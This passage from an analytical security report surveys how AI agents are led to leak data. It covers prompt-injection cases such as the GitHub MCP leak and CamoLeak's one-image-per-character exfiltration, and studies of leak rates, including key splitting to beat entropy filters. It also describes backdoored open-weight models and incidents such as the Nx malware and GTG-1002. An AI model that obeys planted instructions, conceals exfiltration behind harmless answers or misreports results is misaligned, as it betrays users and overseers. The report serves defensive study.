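Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning ones where an outsider could submit an error report. Theft would also require a developer to connect an agent to Sentry and let it run commands. Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on its false errors. This is stronger evidence than Zenity's replica, because some of the agents belonged to real companies, including Fortune 500 firms. According to CPO Magazine, it is unclear whether any attacker has used the technique. Tenet's claim that no security control detects the attack goes too far, since command approval, an isolated environment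 or restricted network access could each interrupt it.

### Public issues and private repositories

A GitHub account often holds both public and private repositories. Any GitHub user can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an agent connected to GitHub can move data from private repositories to public ones.

The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted instructions in an issue on the public one. The account's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, at that time one of Anthropic's newest models, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and described their owner in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to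 South America.

GitHub was both the entry point and the exfiltration channel, so blocking unknown websites would not have helped. Claude's desktop app asks the user to approve each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would prevent the leak, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". This suspicion is plausible, because most testers in Anthropic's later study of permission prompts approved a clearly dangerous command.

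Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack but would also prevent work that spans several repositories. GitHub took a narrower approach in August 2025. According to GitHub (2025), its connector now scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. The scan should catch a pasted API key, but it doesn't look for other private data, such as salaries or product plans.

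The same attack became possible again when GitHub released Agentic Workflows, its own feature for running agents on repositories. Levi's *GitLost* describes how Noma's researchers used an issue in an organisation's public repository to extract data from its private ones.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a more elaborate way to extract data through GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that explains code on GitHub's website. The attacker hid instructions in a pull request description, using GitHub's invisible comments feature. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, including access to private repositories.

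GitHub's content security policy allowed images only from GitHub's own domains. GitHub displays images from other sites through a proxy called Camo, which fetches an address only if GitHub has cryptographically signed it. Copilot could not forge a signature, so Camo would not fetch an address that Copilot made up to carry stolen text.

The researcher had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol in advance and put them all in the hidden comment. Copilot then spelled out the stolen text as a row of images. The browser requested them in order through Camo, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing. An Amazon cloud key has a 20-character identifier and a 40-character secret, so stealing one would take 60 images. Radware later used the same method against ChatGPT, with links instead of images. Both attacks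 got past the safeguard because it checked each address separately, and the stolen text was encoded in the order of the addresses.

In the tests, Copilot leaked the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. It also searched the victim's code for an Amazon key and sent out the result. Legit Security rates the Copilot flaw 9.6 for severity, partly because the attacker could also control Copilot's answers and have it recommend a malicious software package.

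A year later, on 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack that used hidden text in pull requests against users of Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that a reviewer's browser did not display the planted comment, but the reviewer's coding agent read it and could leak data from other projects. The researchers confirmed this with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent worked with the reviewer's permissions, so an attacker could reach projects that only the reviewer could open, according to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026). Microsoft already had a safeguard that marks outside text as untrusted, but had applied it inconsistently.

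Agents inside build systems can run without a reviewer. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan described an attack called Comment and Control, in which coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub leaked keys and tokens from the build environment after reading a stranger's pull request or issue. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that the agents posted the credentials on GitHub as comments or code changes, so the attacker didn't need a server.

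### Repairs and refusals

| Attack | Safeguard that failed | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Studio | Screening for planted instructions | Microsoft blocked the test emails on 24 April 2025, two months after the report, and paid $8,000 |
| Einstein | Keeping search results away from the model | Salesforce says it repaired the flaw on 11 July 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | CSP that listed an expired domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted web addresses by 8 September 2025 |
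| Cursor and Jira | The model's refusals | Cursor called it a "known issue" on 30 June 2025 |
| GitHub connector | Approval of tool calls | GitHub added a scan for credentials in August 2025 |
| CamoLeak | CSP and signed image addresses | GitHub switched off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025 |
| Azure DevOps | Marking of outside text | Manifold reported it to Microsoft |
| False Sentry errors | The model's judgement of outside text | Sentry said it could not fix the root cause |

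Zenity said in August 2025 that vendors had patched its attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot Studio and had marked the others "won't fix". Google and Salesforce then told SecurityWeek that they had fixed the flaws in their products. In its post about Einstein, Zenity wrote that Salesforce had given no date for a fix and that the attack still worked. Both accounts can be true if the post predates 11 July. Salesforce also said it had fixed "the specific issue", so a variant of the attack may still work.

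Cursor replied that users are responsible for reviewing each connector and should use only those that access trusted content. There is a reasonable argument for this, since Jira's connector is supposed to return the text of tickets and Sentry is supposed to accept reports from the public. Invariant Labs likewise calls the GitHub leak an architectural problem that GitHub cannot solve alone, because the connector's code has no flaw. As with the trifecta, the danger comes from combining parts that each work as intended.

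The argument is weaker for Cursor than for Sentry or GitHub's connector, because Cursor makes the agent and decides what auto-run permits. It could have made External-File Protection block reading, which would have stopped the second test without affecting tickets. Its advice to avoid untrusted content also rules out using the agent with any Jira project that receives support requests.

The repairs differ in strength. The Decoder reports Zenity's distinction between soft boundaries, such as training and filters, and hard boundaries, which make an action technically impossible. GitHub's removal of images is a hard boundary. Microsoft's repair of Copilot Studio appears to be a filter, and Zenity expects differently worded prompts to get past it. But hard boundaries also limit what users can do, and Zenity contends that vendors often relax them under competitive pressure.

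### What a successful demonstration can establish

A demonstration proves that an outsider's text could expose the data in one configuration on one date. That is enough to justify a repair, but it does not establish the attack's success rate. Even a success on the first try is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 5%. Researchers usually try more than once. Zenity's researcher kept rewriting the tickets until the attack on Cursor worked, which shows that some wording succeeded but not how often a typical wording would.

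A demonstration on a replica with ten rows of data does not show how many of the 3,000 exposed Copilot Studio agents are vulnerable to the same attack. Those agents differ in their tools, permissions and instructions, and testing them without their owners' consent would probably be illegal.

Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Zenity offers a product for Copilot Studio, the platform it attacked. Invariant Labs recommends its own scanners in its post about GitHub, and Noma had recently raised $100 million when it published ForcedLeak. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but describes Zenity's as sobering.

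This commercial interest gives little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Microsoft confirmed Zenity's finding and paid for it, and GitHub dropped a feature because of CamoLeak. Guan wrote Comment and Control with researchers at Johns Hopkins University (AuthorityGate, 2026), and they found the same weakness in three vendors' agents. The interest matters more for which results companies publish and how they describe them. A security company gains little from reporting that an agent resisted an attack, and it gains attention by describing dozens of extracted records as an entire CRM.

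Vendors have the opposite incentive. Google told SecurityWeek in 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice and that most of the work on it was academic. Demonstrations can't show how often attackers use it, so investigators would have to look for actual victims to find out.

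## Controlled experiments on how often agents leak data

Published demonstrations rarely count failed attempts. In a controlled experiment, researchers build an agent, plant a fake secret, run a fixed set of attacks and record every outcome. Rall and colleagues did this with an agent that could search the web, and Lan and colleagues with one that automatically previewed links. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of agents that shared the work.

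| | Rall and colleagues | Lan and colleagues | Naik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | More than two dozen | One small open model, Qwen2.5 7B | Five, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Tools | Web reader, search of a company knowledge base | Web requests | Database search, email |
| Planted secret | Confidential entry on "Project Alpha" | API key | Employees' Social Security numbers |
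| Runs | 1,068 per model | 480 | 3,000 per model |
| What counted as success | The secret reached the researchers' server | Any request reached the researchers' server | The exact numbers reached the attacker's email address |
| Stages tested | Search, collection, exit | Exit | Search, collection, exit |

None of the three studies tested the whole attack chain. Rall's and Lan's teams sent the agent straight to the hostile page, and Naik's team put the attacker's text in a table that the agent searched. The results therefore leave out most of the uncertainty at the entry stage, where an agent may never come across that text. None of the teams tried to reuse a stolen credential either.

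### Leaks through a web tool

Rall and colleagues used 89 attack templates, each in its plain form and in 11 altered forms, including a Hindi translation, a shortened version and versions with invisible characters. They ran each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on each model.

xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of runs. Inception's Mercury followed with 29.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B with 28.3%. Most of the other models leaked in fewer than 10% of runs, and several never did, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano.

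Larger models did not consistently leak less data. The 405-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked in 0.1% of runs and the 70-billion version in 6.0%, but among the Qwen3 models the larger one leaked more. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that training matters more than size. Rall and colleagues attribute OpenAI's low rates to training that teaches its models to rank instructions from developers and users above text that arrives through tools.

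The plain templates worked best, succeeding in just over 12% of runs across all models. Disguising the text mostly lowered the success rate because it made the instructions harder for the model to follow. No model could decode instructions written in binary, for example. A disguise might still help an attacker get past a filter, but this agent had none. Some of the most effective templates had been public since 2023.

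A model can also score zero because it is too weak to look up a secret, put it in a web address and open that address. Naik and colleagues dropped two models from their study because the models could not handle even ordinary requests. The zeros for the smallest models in Rall's study, such as Amazon's Nova Micro, may therefore be poor evidence of resistance. Claude Sonnet 4 is much more capable, so its zero is better evidence.

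### Leaks that do not appear in the answer

Lan and colleagues hid instructions in a web page's title, description, body or link text. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent's software fetched this text and added it to the model's context. The researchers monitored the network traffic instead of relying on the agent's answer.

The researchers' server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs with planted text (88%). It received none in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests.

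In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless, so checking only the answers would have missed those leaks. The model produces its tool calls separately from its final answer, so it can send out a key and then write a good summary.

The 88% figure is a poor estimate for a workplace assistant. The researchers used a small model, put the key directly into its context and gave it a system prompt that explained little beyond how to call a tool. However, they also used simple attack texts, and they argue that better ones would succeed more often.

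The finding about harmless-looking answers probably applies more widely. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models and found that an attack stays hidden if the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the planted instruction. Attackers can word the instruction to encourage this. The tests covered only single exchanges, and a user might notice something wrong in a longer conversation.

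### Splitting a secret across requests

In half of their runs, Lan and colleagues had the agent split the key into four pieces and send each in a separate request. This defeats a filter that inspects one request at a time, because no single request contains the whole key.

Suppose a company's filter looks for values that resemble randomly generated keys. It calculates each value's Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are:

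H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the value that consists of character i. The filter blocks any value that scores above 3.5 bits per character.

| Value in the request | Entropy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| quarterly-report | 3.25 | Passes |
| q7Rk2mZx9TbV4nLd (an invented key) | 4.00 | Blocked |
| q7Rk | 2.00 | Passes |
| 2mZx | 2.00 | Passes |
| 9TbV | 2.00 | Passes |
| 4nLd | 2.00 | Passes |

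The attacker's server joins the four pieces to recover the whole key. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a four-character value scores at most log₂ 4 = 2 and even the word "otters" scores 2.25, so a filter that caught the pieces would also block nearly everything else.

A filter that stored earlier requests could also join the pieces, but it would have to identify which requests belong together. An attacker could make that harder by using several servers or waiting between requests. The attacks on ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot Chat that leaked data one character at a time exploited the same gap.

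Splitting the key makes the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the server in 99% of the runs that sent the key whole, but in only 77% of the runs that split it. The study does not report how often all four pieces arrived. If each piece independently had a 90% chance of arriving, the attacker would get the full key 66% of the time. An attacker missing one piece of four letters or digits would face nearly 15 million possible combinations.

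Lan and colleagues also report that the share of runs whose first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%, and present this as evidence that splitting avoids detection. But they count a fragment of the key as sensitive data, so some of the drop may come from runs whose first request contained no part of the key, and those would be failed attacks rather than concealed ones.

### One injected agent in a group

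Companies sometimes divide work among several agents. A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, receives the employee's request, passes parts of it to specialised agents and combines their replies. In Naik and colleagues' test, one specialised agent searched a staff database and another sent emails.

The database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the person asking had permission, so an attacker couldn't get the numbers by asking it directly. But the attacker could add text to the public table and wait for someone with more access to use the agent.

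1. An employee with access to the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted text along with the answer and retrieves the Social Security numbers.
3. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator with an instruction to email them to the attacker's address.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to the email agent, which sends the message.

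The access control worked as designed at every step, because the employee was entitled to see the numbers. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the planted instruction passes through three agents.

GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers in roughly one run in 4 to 9, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew how it was organised. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them in one run in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 in one run in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the database's structure from the attacker reduced leaks only slightly.

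These attacks were easier to notice than Lan's. With the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of ordinary questions correctly without an attack, but only about 63% when the table contained planted text. Employees might well have complained about the bad answers before anyone discovered the leak.

The researchers also mixed the strongest and weakest models. When Claude Sonnet 4 coordinated agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the group's leak rate ranged from 1 in 16 runs to 1 in 6. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet received what looked like a normal message from another agent. When GPT-4.1 mini coordinated agents that ran on Sonnet, leaks were rare or absent. A company that can afford a highly resistant model for only one role should therefore probably use it to read outside text, even if the orchestrator seems more important.

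Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on what the attacker asked for. In a version without the email agent, the attacker used planted text to tell the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. Sonnet did so in about one run in 78 with the smallest database and less often with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have made it sensitive to suspicious email addresses in particular, but they did not test this.

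### Models trained to leak

An attacker can also train a model to steal data from whoever installs it. Anyone may copy and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can publish an altered version for companies to download and run on their own computers.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) altered a small model so that, when it had a suitable tool, it sent out a secret from its host system and then answered the user normally. It still sent the secret in all 20 trials in which the system prompt prohibited this. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models to retrieve stored information about a user when the user's question involved particular subjects, and to send it out in what looked like a search. The attacker's server could then return text that led the user to reveal more.

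Filters that scan incoming text for planted instructions have nothing to find in these attacks, because the attacker put the leaking behaviour into the model's parameters before the company installed it. The user's question is genuine and the documents can be clean. Testing the model in an ordinary chat may also miss the problem, since the model leaks only under certain conditions. Controls on tool calls and network traffic can still work, because the data have to leave the company's systems.

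In these two studies, the attacker chose and trained the model, so the success rates are not comparable with those for prompt injection. These results matter to companies that install models from sources they cannot verify. A company that uses a model hosted by its developer has to trust that developer instead.

### Rates for current models

The three experiments on planted text used models that are now old. More recent figures come from public contests and system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. Most of these tests measure whether an agent carries out any harmful planted instruction, which could be to delete files or make a payment as well as to steal data.

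The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that every model failed at least once. The full study, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes, so the contest is more independent than a developer's own tests, although the developers took part in it.

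Gray Swan turned 1,804 of the contest attacks into a benchmark, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
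| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest model from another company, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's models had low failure rates against direct attacks through the chat and higher ones against indirect attacks through tools and outside content.

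Fable 5.1's 1% is a very good result, but it measures resistance to attacks that people had developed against other models, and attackers who target Fable 5.1 can adapt their attacks to it.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic also had its models tested with Shade, a Gray Swan system that learns from failed attacks. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. It later repeated the test with a version of Shade that had trained longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before acting. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

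| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In the same scenarios, a stronger attacker raised Opus 5's rate from under 3% to over 90%. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so a company that chose between them based on the first result would have picked the wrong model for resisting a determined attacker.

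Anthropic fairly calls this test highly permissive, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker would usually have to practice on a copy of the agent without knowing exactly how the company had set up the original.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a request that might involve hacking. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse if it had answered everything. Customers get the combined system in any case. Anthropic has since replaced this version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude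 Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026).

Google DeepMind also found that results depended on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and their best attempts. An attack succeeded if the target model made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task.

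Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant Google model in the study. Three weaker Gemini models attacked it in 100 scenarios, with 150 tries at each, and failed in all of them. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. Argon also succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 scenarios and against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash in 99 each. Attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models.

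The 34% refers to harmless tool calls, such as recording a made-up blood pressure reading, rather than data theft. The researchers chose harmless calls to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model might record the reading and still refuse to email a password. Google had also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

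VentureBeat reports that a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, and that 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be easy to break and others very hard.

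The success rate per attempt can be very different from the rate per scenario in the same test. The older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The rate per attempt is more relevant to an attacker who sends one untested email, and the rate per scenario is more relevant to one who can rehearse.

### Why the rates differ

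The strength of the attack probably accounts for the largest differences. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier systems that trained models to write injections found no successful attacks on leading models, and so had nothing to learn from. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that weak test attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. A score of zero is informative only if the same attacker has succeeded against a comparable system.

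The type of task also matters, but not in a consistent direction. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test but often failed when it operated a computer through the screen. Fable 5.1 showed the reverse pattern, with an attack success rate of 0.07% when it operated a computer and 57% in coding against the stronger attacker. The attackers and scenarios differed, so these results do not show that either kind of work is inherently safer.

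Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 460 trials on two small models and found that the injection's position in the sequence of tool calls affected the results more than any other factor. Cleaning only the first tool's output would have caught 67% of the successful attacks. A benchmark that always plants the injection in the same position could therefore make an agent look considerably safer or more vulnerable than it is.

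Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *INFUSE* (2026) reported an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when fixed rules did. Lan used a lenient standard that counted any request to the server as a success. Naik's standard was strict because the right data sent to the wrong address counted as a failure.

### From a test rate to a company's risk

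Naik and colleagues warn that a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a 100-person company's sensitive data within five days. The arithmetic works if each employee asks one question a day and every question brings up the planted text, which gives 500 chances for a leak. If only one question in 50 brought it up, reaching 500 chances would take 250 working days. With the same model and leak rate, the company's risk therefore varies greatly with how often questions bring up the planted text, which the experiment did not measure.

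The estimate of one in 500 is uncertain. It matches o4-mini's single success in one set of 500 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

A company would also need to know how many people are trying to attack it and the other factors in the toy probability model, such as which exits are open. Even one successful attack can leak a lot of data, since a single email in Naik's test contained every employee's number.

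Test rates can also overstate the risk. Experimenters plant a secret that is easy to find, and some put it directly into the model's context. They make sure the agent reads the hostile text, and they often switch off the safeguards that customers would have. In Anthropic's browser test, for instance, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none of the 1,100 attempts with auto mode on, though those attacks had been developed against an older model.

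Testing complete products would remove some of these differences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes for indirect prompt injection against agents in the software that customers use. The contest's results should be more useful to buyers than tests of a model alone, but they will not cover the connectors, permissions and forgotten passwords that vary between companies.

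## Real thefts involving AI agents

Attackers have already stolen thousands of credentials in incidents that involved AI products. In the best-documented cases, they used a connector's tokens, ordered agents to search machines the attackers had already infected, or ran their own agents. None of these thefts depended on instructions planted for an agent to find, so a model that ignored all planted text would not have stopped them.

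### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Salesloft, a sales software company, offers an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave access to their customer records. In August 2025, a group used stolen copies of those tokens to export the records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of the thefts, published for Google, which tracks the group as UNC6395. The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The group counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce system and then exported large volumes of them. In one query, it requested up to 10,000 support cases, which, like Jira tickets, are a good place to look for credentials. The group then searched the exported data for passwords, keys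 to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google concluded that the group's main aim was to steal credentials.

The thieves ran scripts that presented valid tokens to Salesforce. They did not have to deceive a model, and the chatbot played no part in the search. CyberScoop's headline *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI agent* is accurate about the product but could give the impression that the AI had malfunctioned. Any connected sales tool with the same tokens would have been equally useful to a thief. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes several intrusions in which attackers abused tokens belonging to Gainsight, another product that customers connect to Salesforce.

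Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. These are companies whose data the tokens could have opened, so fewer may have had data stolen. The breach also extended beyond Salesforce. Google found on 28 August that the group had used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

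Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. This ended access to the records, but each customer still had to find and replace the credentials in the exported copies. Nobody has published how many of those credentials worked or what they gave access to. Google's August account also leaves out how the group got the tokens.

The group deleted its query jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained, so customers could search them for the queries. Login alerts were of little use because a program with a valid token does not log in the way an employee does. Google Cloud recommends limiting what each outside application can read and setting alerts for unusual volumes of data. Either measure would also limit a hijacked agent, although an agent that sends out a single password would not trigger a volume alert.

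### Agents used as search tools: the Nx compromise

Nx is a set of open-source tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, an automated check on proposed code changes ran text from a change's title as a command. The attackers exploited this to steal the token Nx used to publish releases. Their versions lacked the signature that shows where a genuine release was built, but npm does not block unsigned packages. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours.

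When a developer installed one, the theft went as follows:

1. Ordinary code in the package collected environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens.
2. The code checked whether the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q was on the machine.
3. If so, it started the agent with its approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to hold credentials, cryptocurrency wallets or settings.
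4. Ordinary code copied the listed files and posted everything in a new public repository under the developer's own GitHub account.

The attackers used the agents to search, not to gain new rights, because the package already ran with the developer's permissions. A request in plain English is easy to vary, which makes it harder for security software to recognise than the fixed list of targets a conventional program needs. Snyk believes this was one of the first documented cases of malware using coding agents in this way.

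The agents were poor at finding sensitive files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyses leaked data from over a thousand of the victims. Only about half had one of the three agents installed, and some of those installations had no credit or were misconfigured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because by default it can only read the project folder. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own directory and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

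The agents produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files they picked out contained fewer than 100 distinct working credentials, while the whole leak contained more than 2,000. Ordinary code therefore found at least 95% of the working credentials. But these agents dated from summer 2025, and the attackers were still experimenting, using at least three versions of the request within hours. A current agent would probably search better if it agreed to search.

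Posting the results on GitHub meant the attackers didn't need to run a server, but it let anyone else copy the data. More than 1,700 users had credentials exposed. In a second phase, which GitGuardian (2025) dates to 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations, and found thousands more working credentials inside them. A few days later, the attackers used two compromised users' accounts to expose another 500 repositories from a single organisation.

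Slow revocation made this worse. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the first repositories. The share fell to about 5% only when GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Datadog Security Labs reports that attackers, believed to be the same group, used leftover tokens three weeks later to start Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread from one npm project to the next. According to Google Cloud, attackers in an intrusion that grew out of the Nx compromise went from a developer's machine to full control of a company's cloud systems in under 72 hours.

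Some Nx users may have run the malware without any data leaving their machines because they did not have GitHub's command-line tool. Nobody knows how many did, or who downloaded the stolen data while it was public.

### Agents run by attackers: GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

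The attackers used Claude themselves rather than hijacking an assistant that belonged to the victims. They connected it through MCP to standard tools for scanning networks and cracking passwords, and falsely told it that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. One version of the Nx malware had used much the same cover story, and Wiz found that it led to refusals. Splitting up the operation may explain the different result, since the Nx malware had to put its whole request in one message.

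Anthropic attributes most of the credential theft to Claude. After a human operator gave approval, Claude queried internal services, extracted certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials it found on databases, internal interfaces and logging systems. It recorded which systems each credential gave access to. In one database theft, it logged in with a stolen credential, copied account details and password hashes (the scrambled form in which systems store passwords), created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value. Claude's work took two to six hours, and the human's review took 5 to 20 minutes.

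Trying every stolen credential on every system is slow and tedious for a person. If an agent can do it, large, unsorted hauls like those from Drift and Nx become more valuable, because thieves no longer have to pick out the promising credentials by hand.

Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But its assessment concerned models from 2025, and an attacker can easily check a credential by trying to log in.

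The report's most quoted figure is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic bases this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and says it can see only what happens in Claude. The total would leave out anything the operators did with other tools, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Outside specialists objected mainly to the lack of evidence they could check. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses an attacker used, so that others can search their own logs, but Anthropic published none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this to CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". According to Live Science, experts also disagreed about how much of the attack the model had run by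 itself.

Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so Beaumont's point about techniques does not contradict its account. The company presented the use of a model to operate those tools as the new element. The missing indicators are a more serious problem. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders cannot tell from the report whether they were among the victims. The Express Tribune notes that the names of the breached organisations and the amount of data taken are also unknown. Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making its model look capable and its monitoring look effective. However, the company also had to admit that its product had helped spies, which makes outright invention unlikely.

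In August 2025, before the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to harvest credentials and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. People directed that operation much more closely than the GTG-1002 one.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems and report flaws, so this was not a theft.

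Cathedral says its agents found a way in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic buys for sales, personnel and administration. By its account, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral says that it kept data access to a minimum and that the result should be a wake-up call for American companies.

Anthropic confirms that the researchers entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), its spokesperson added that the systems held some business contacts and basic account records of customers, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did.

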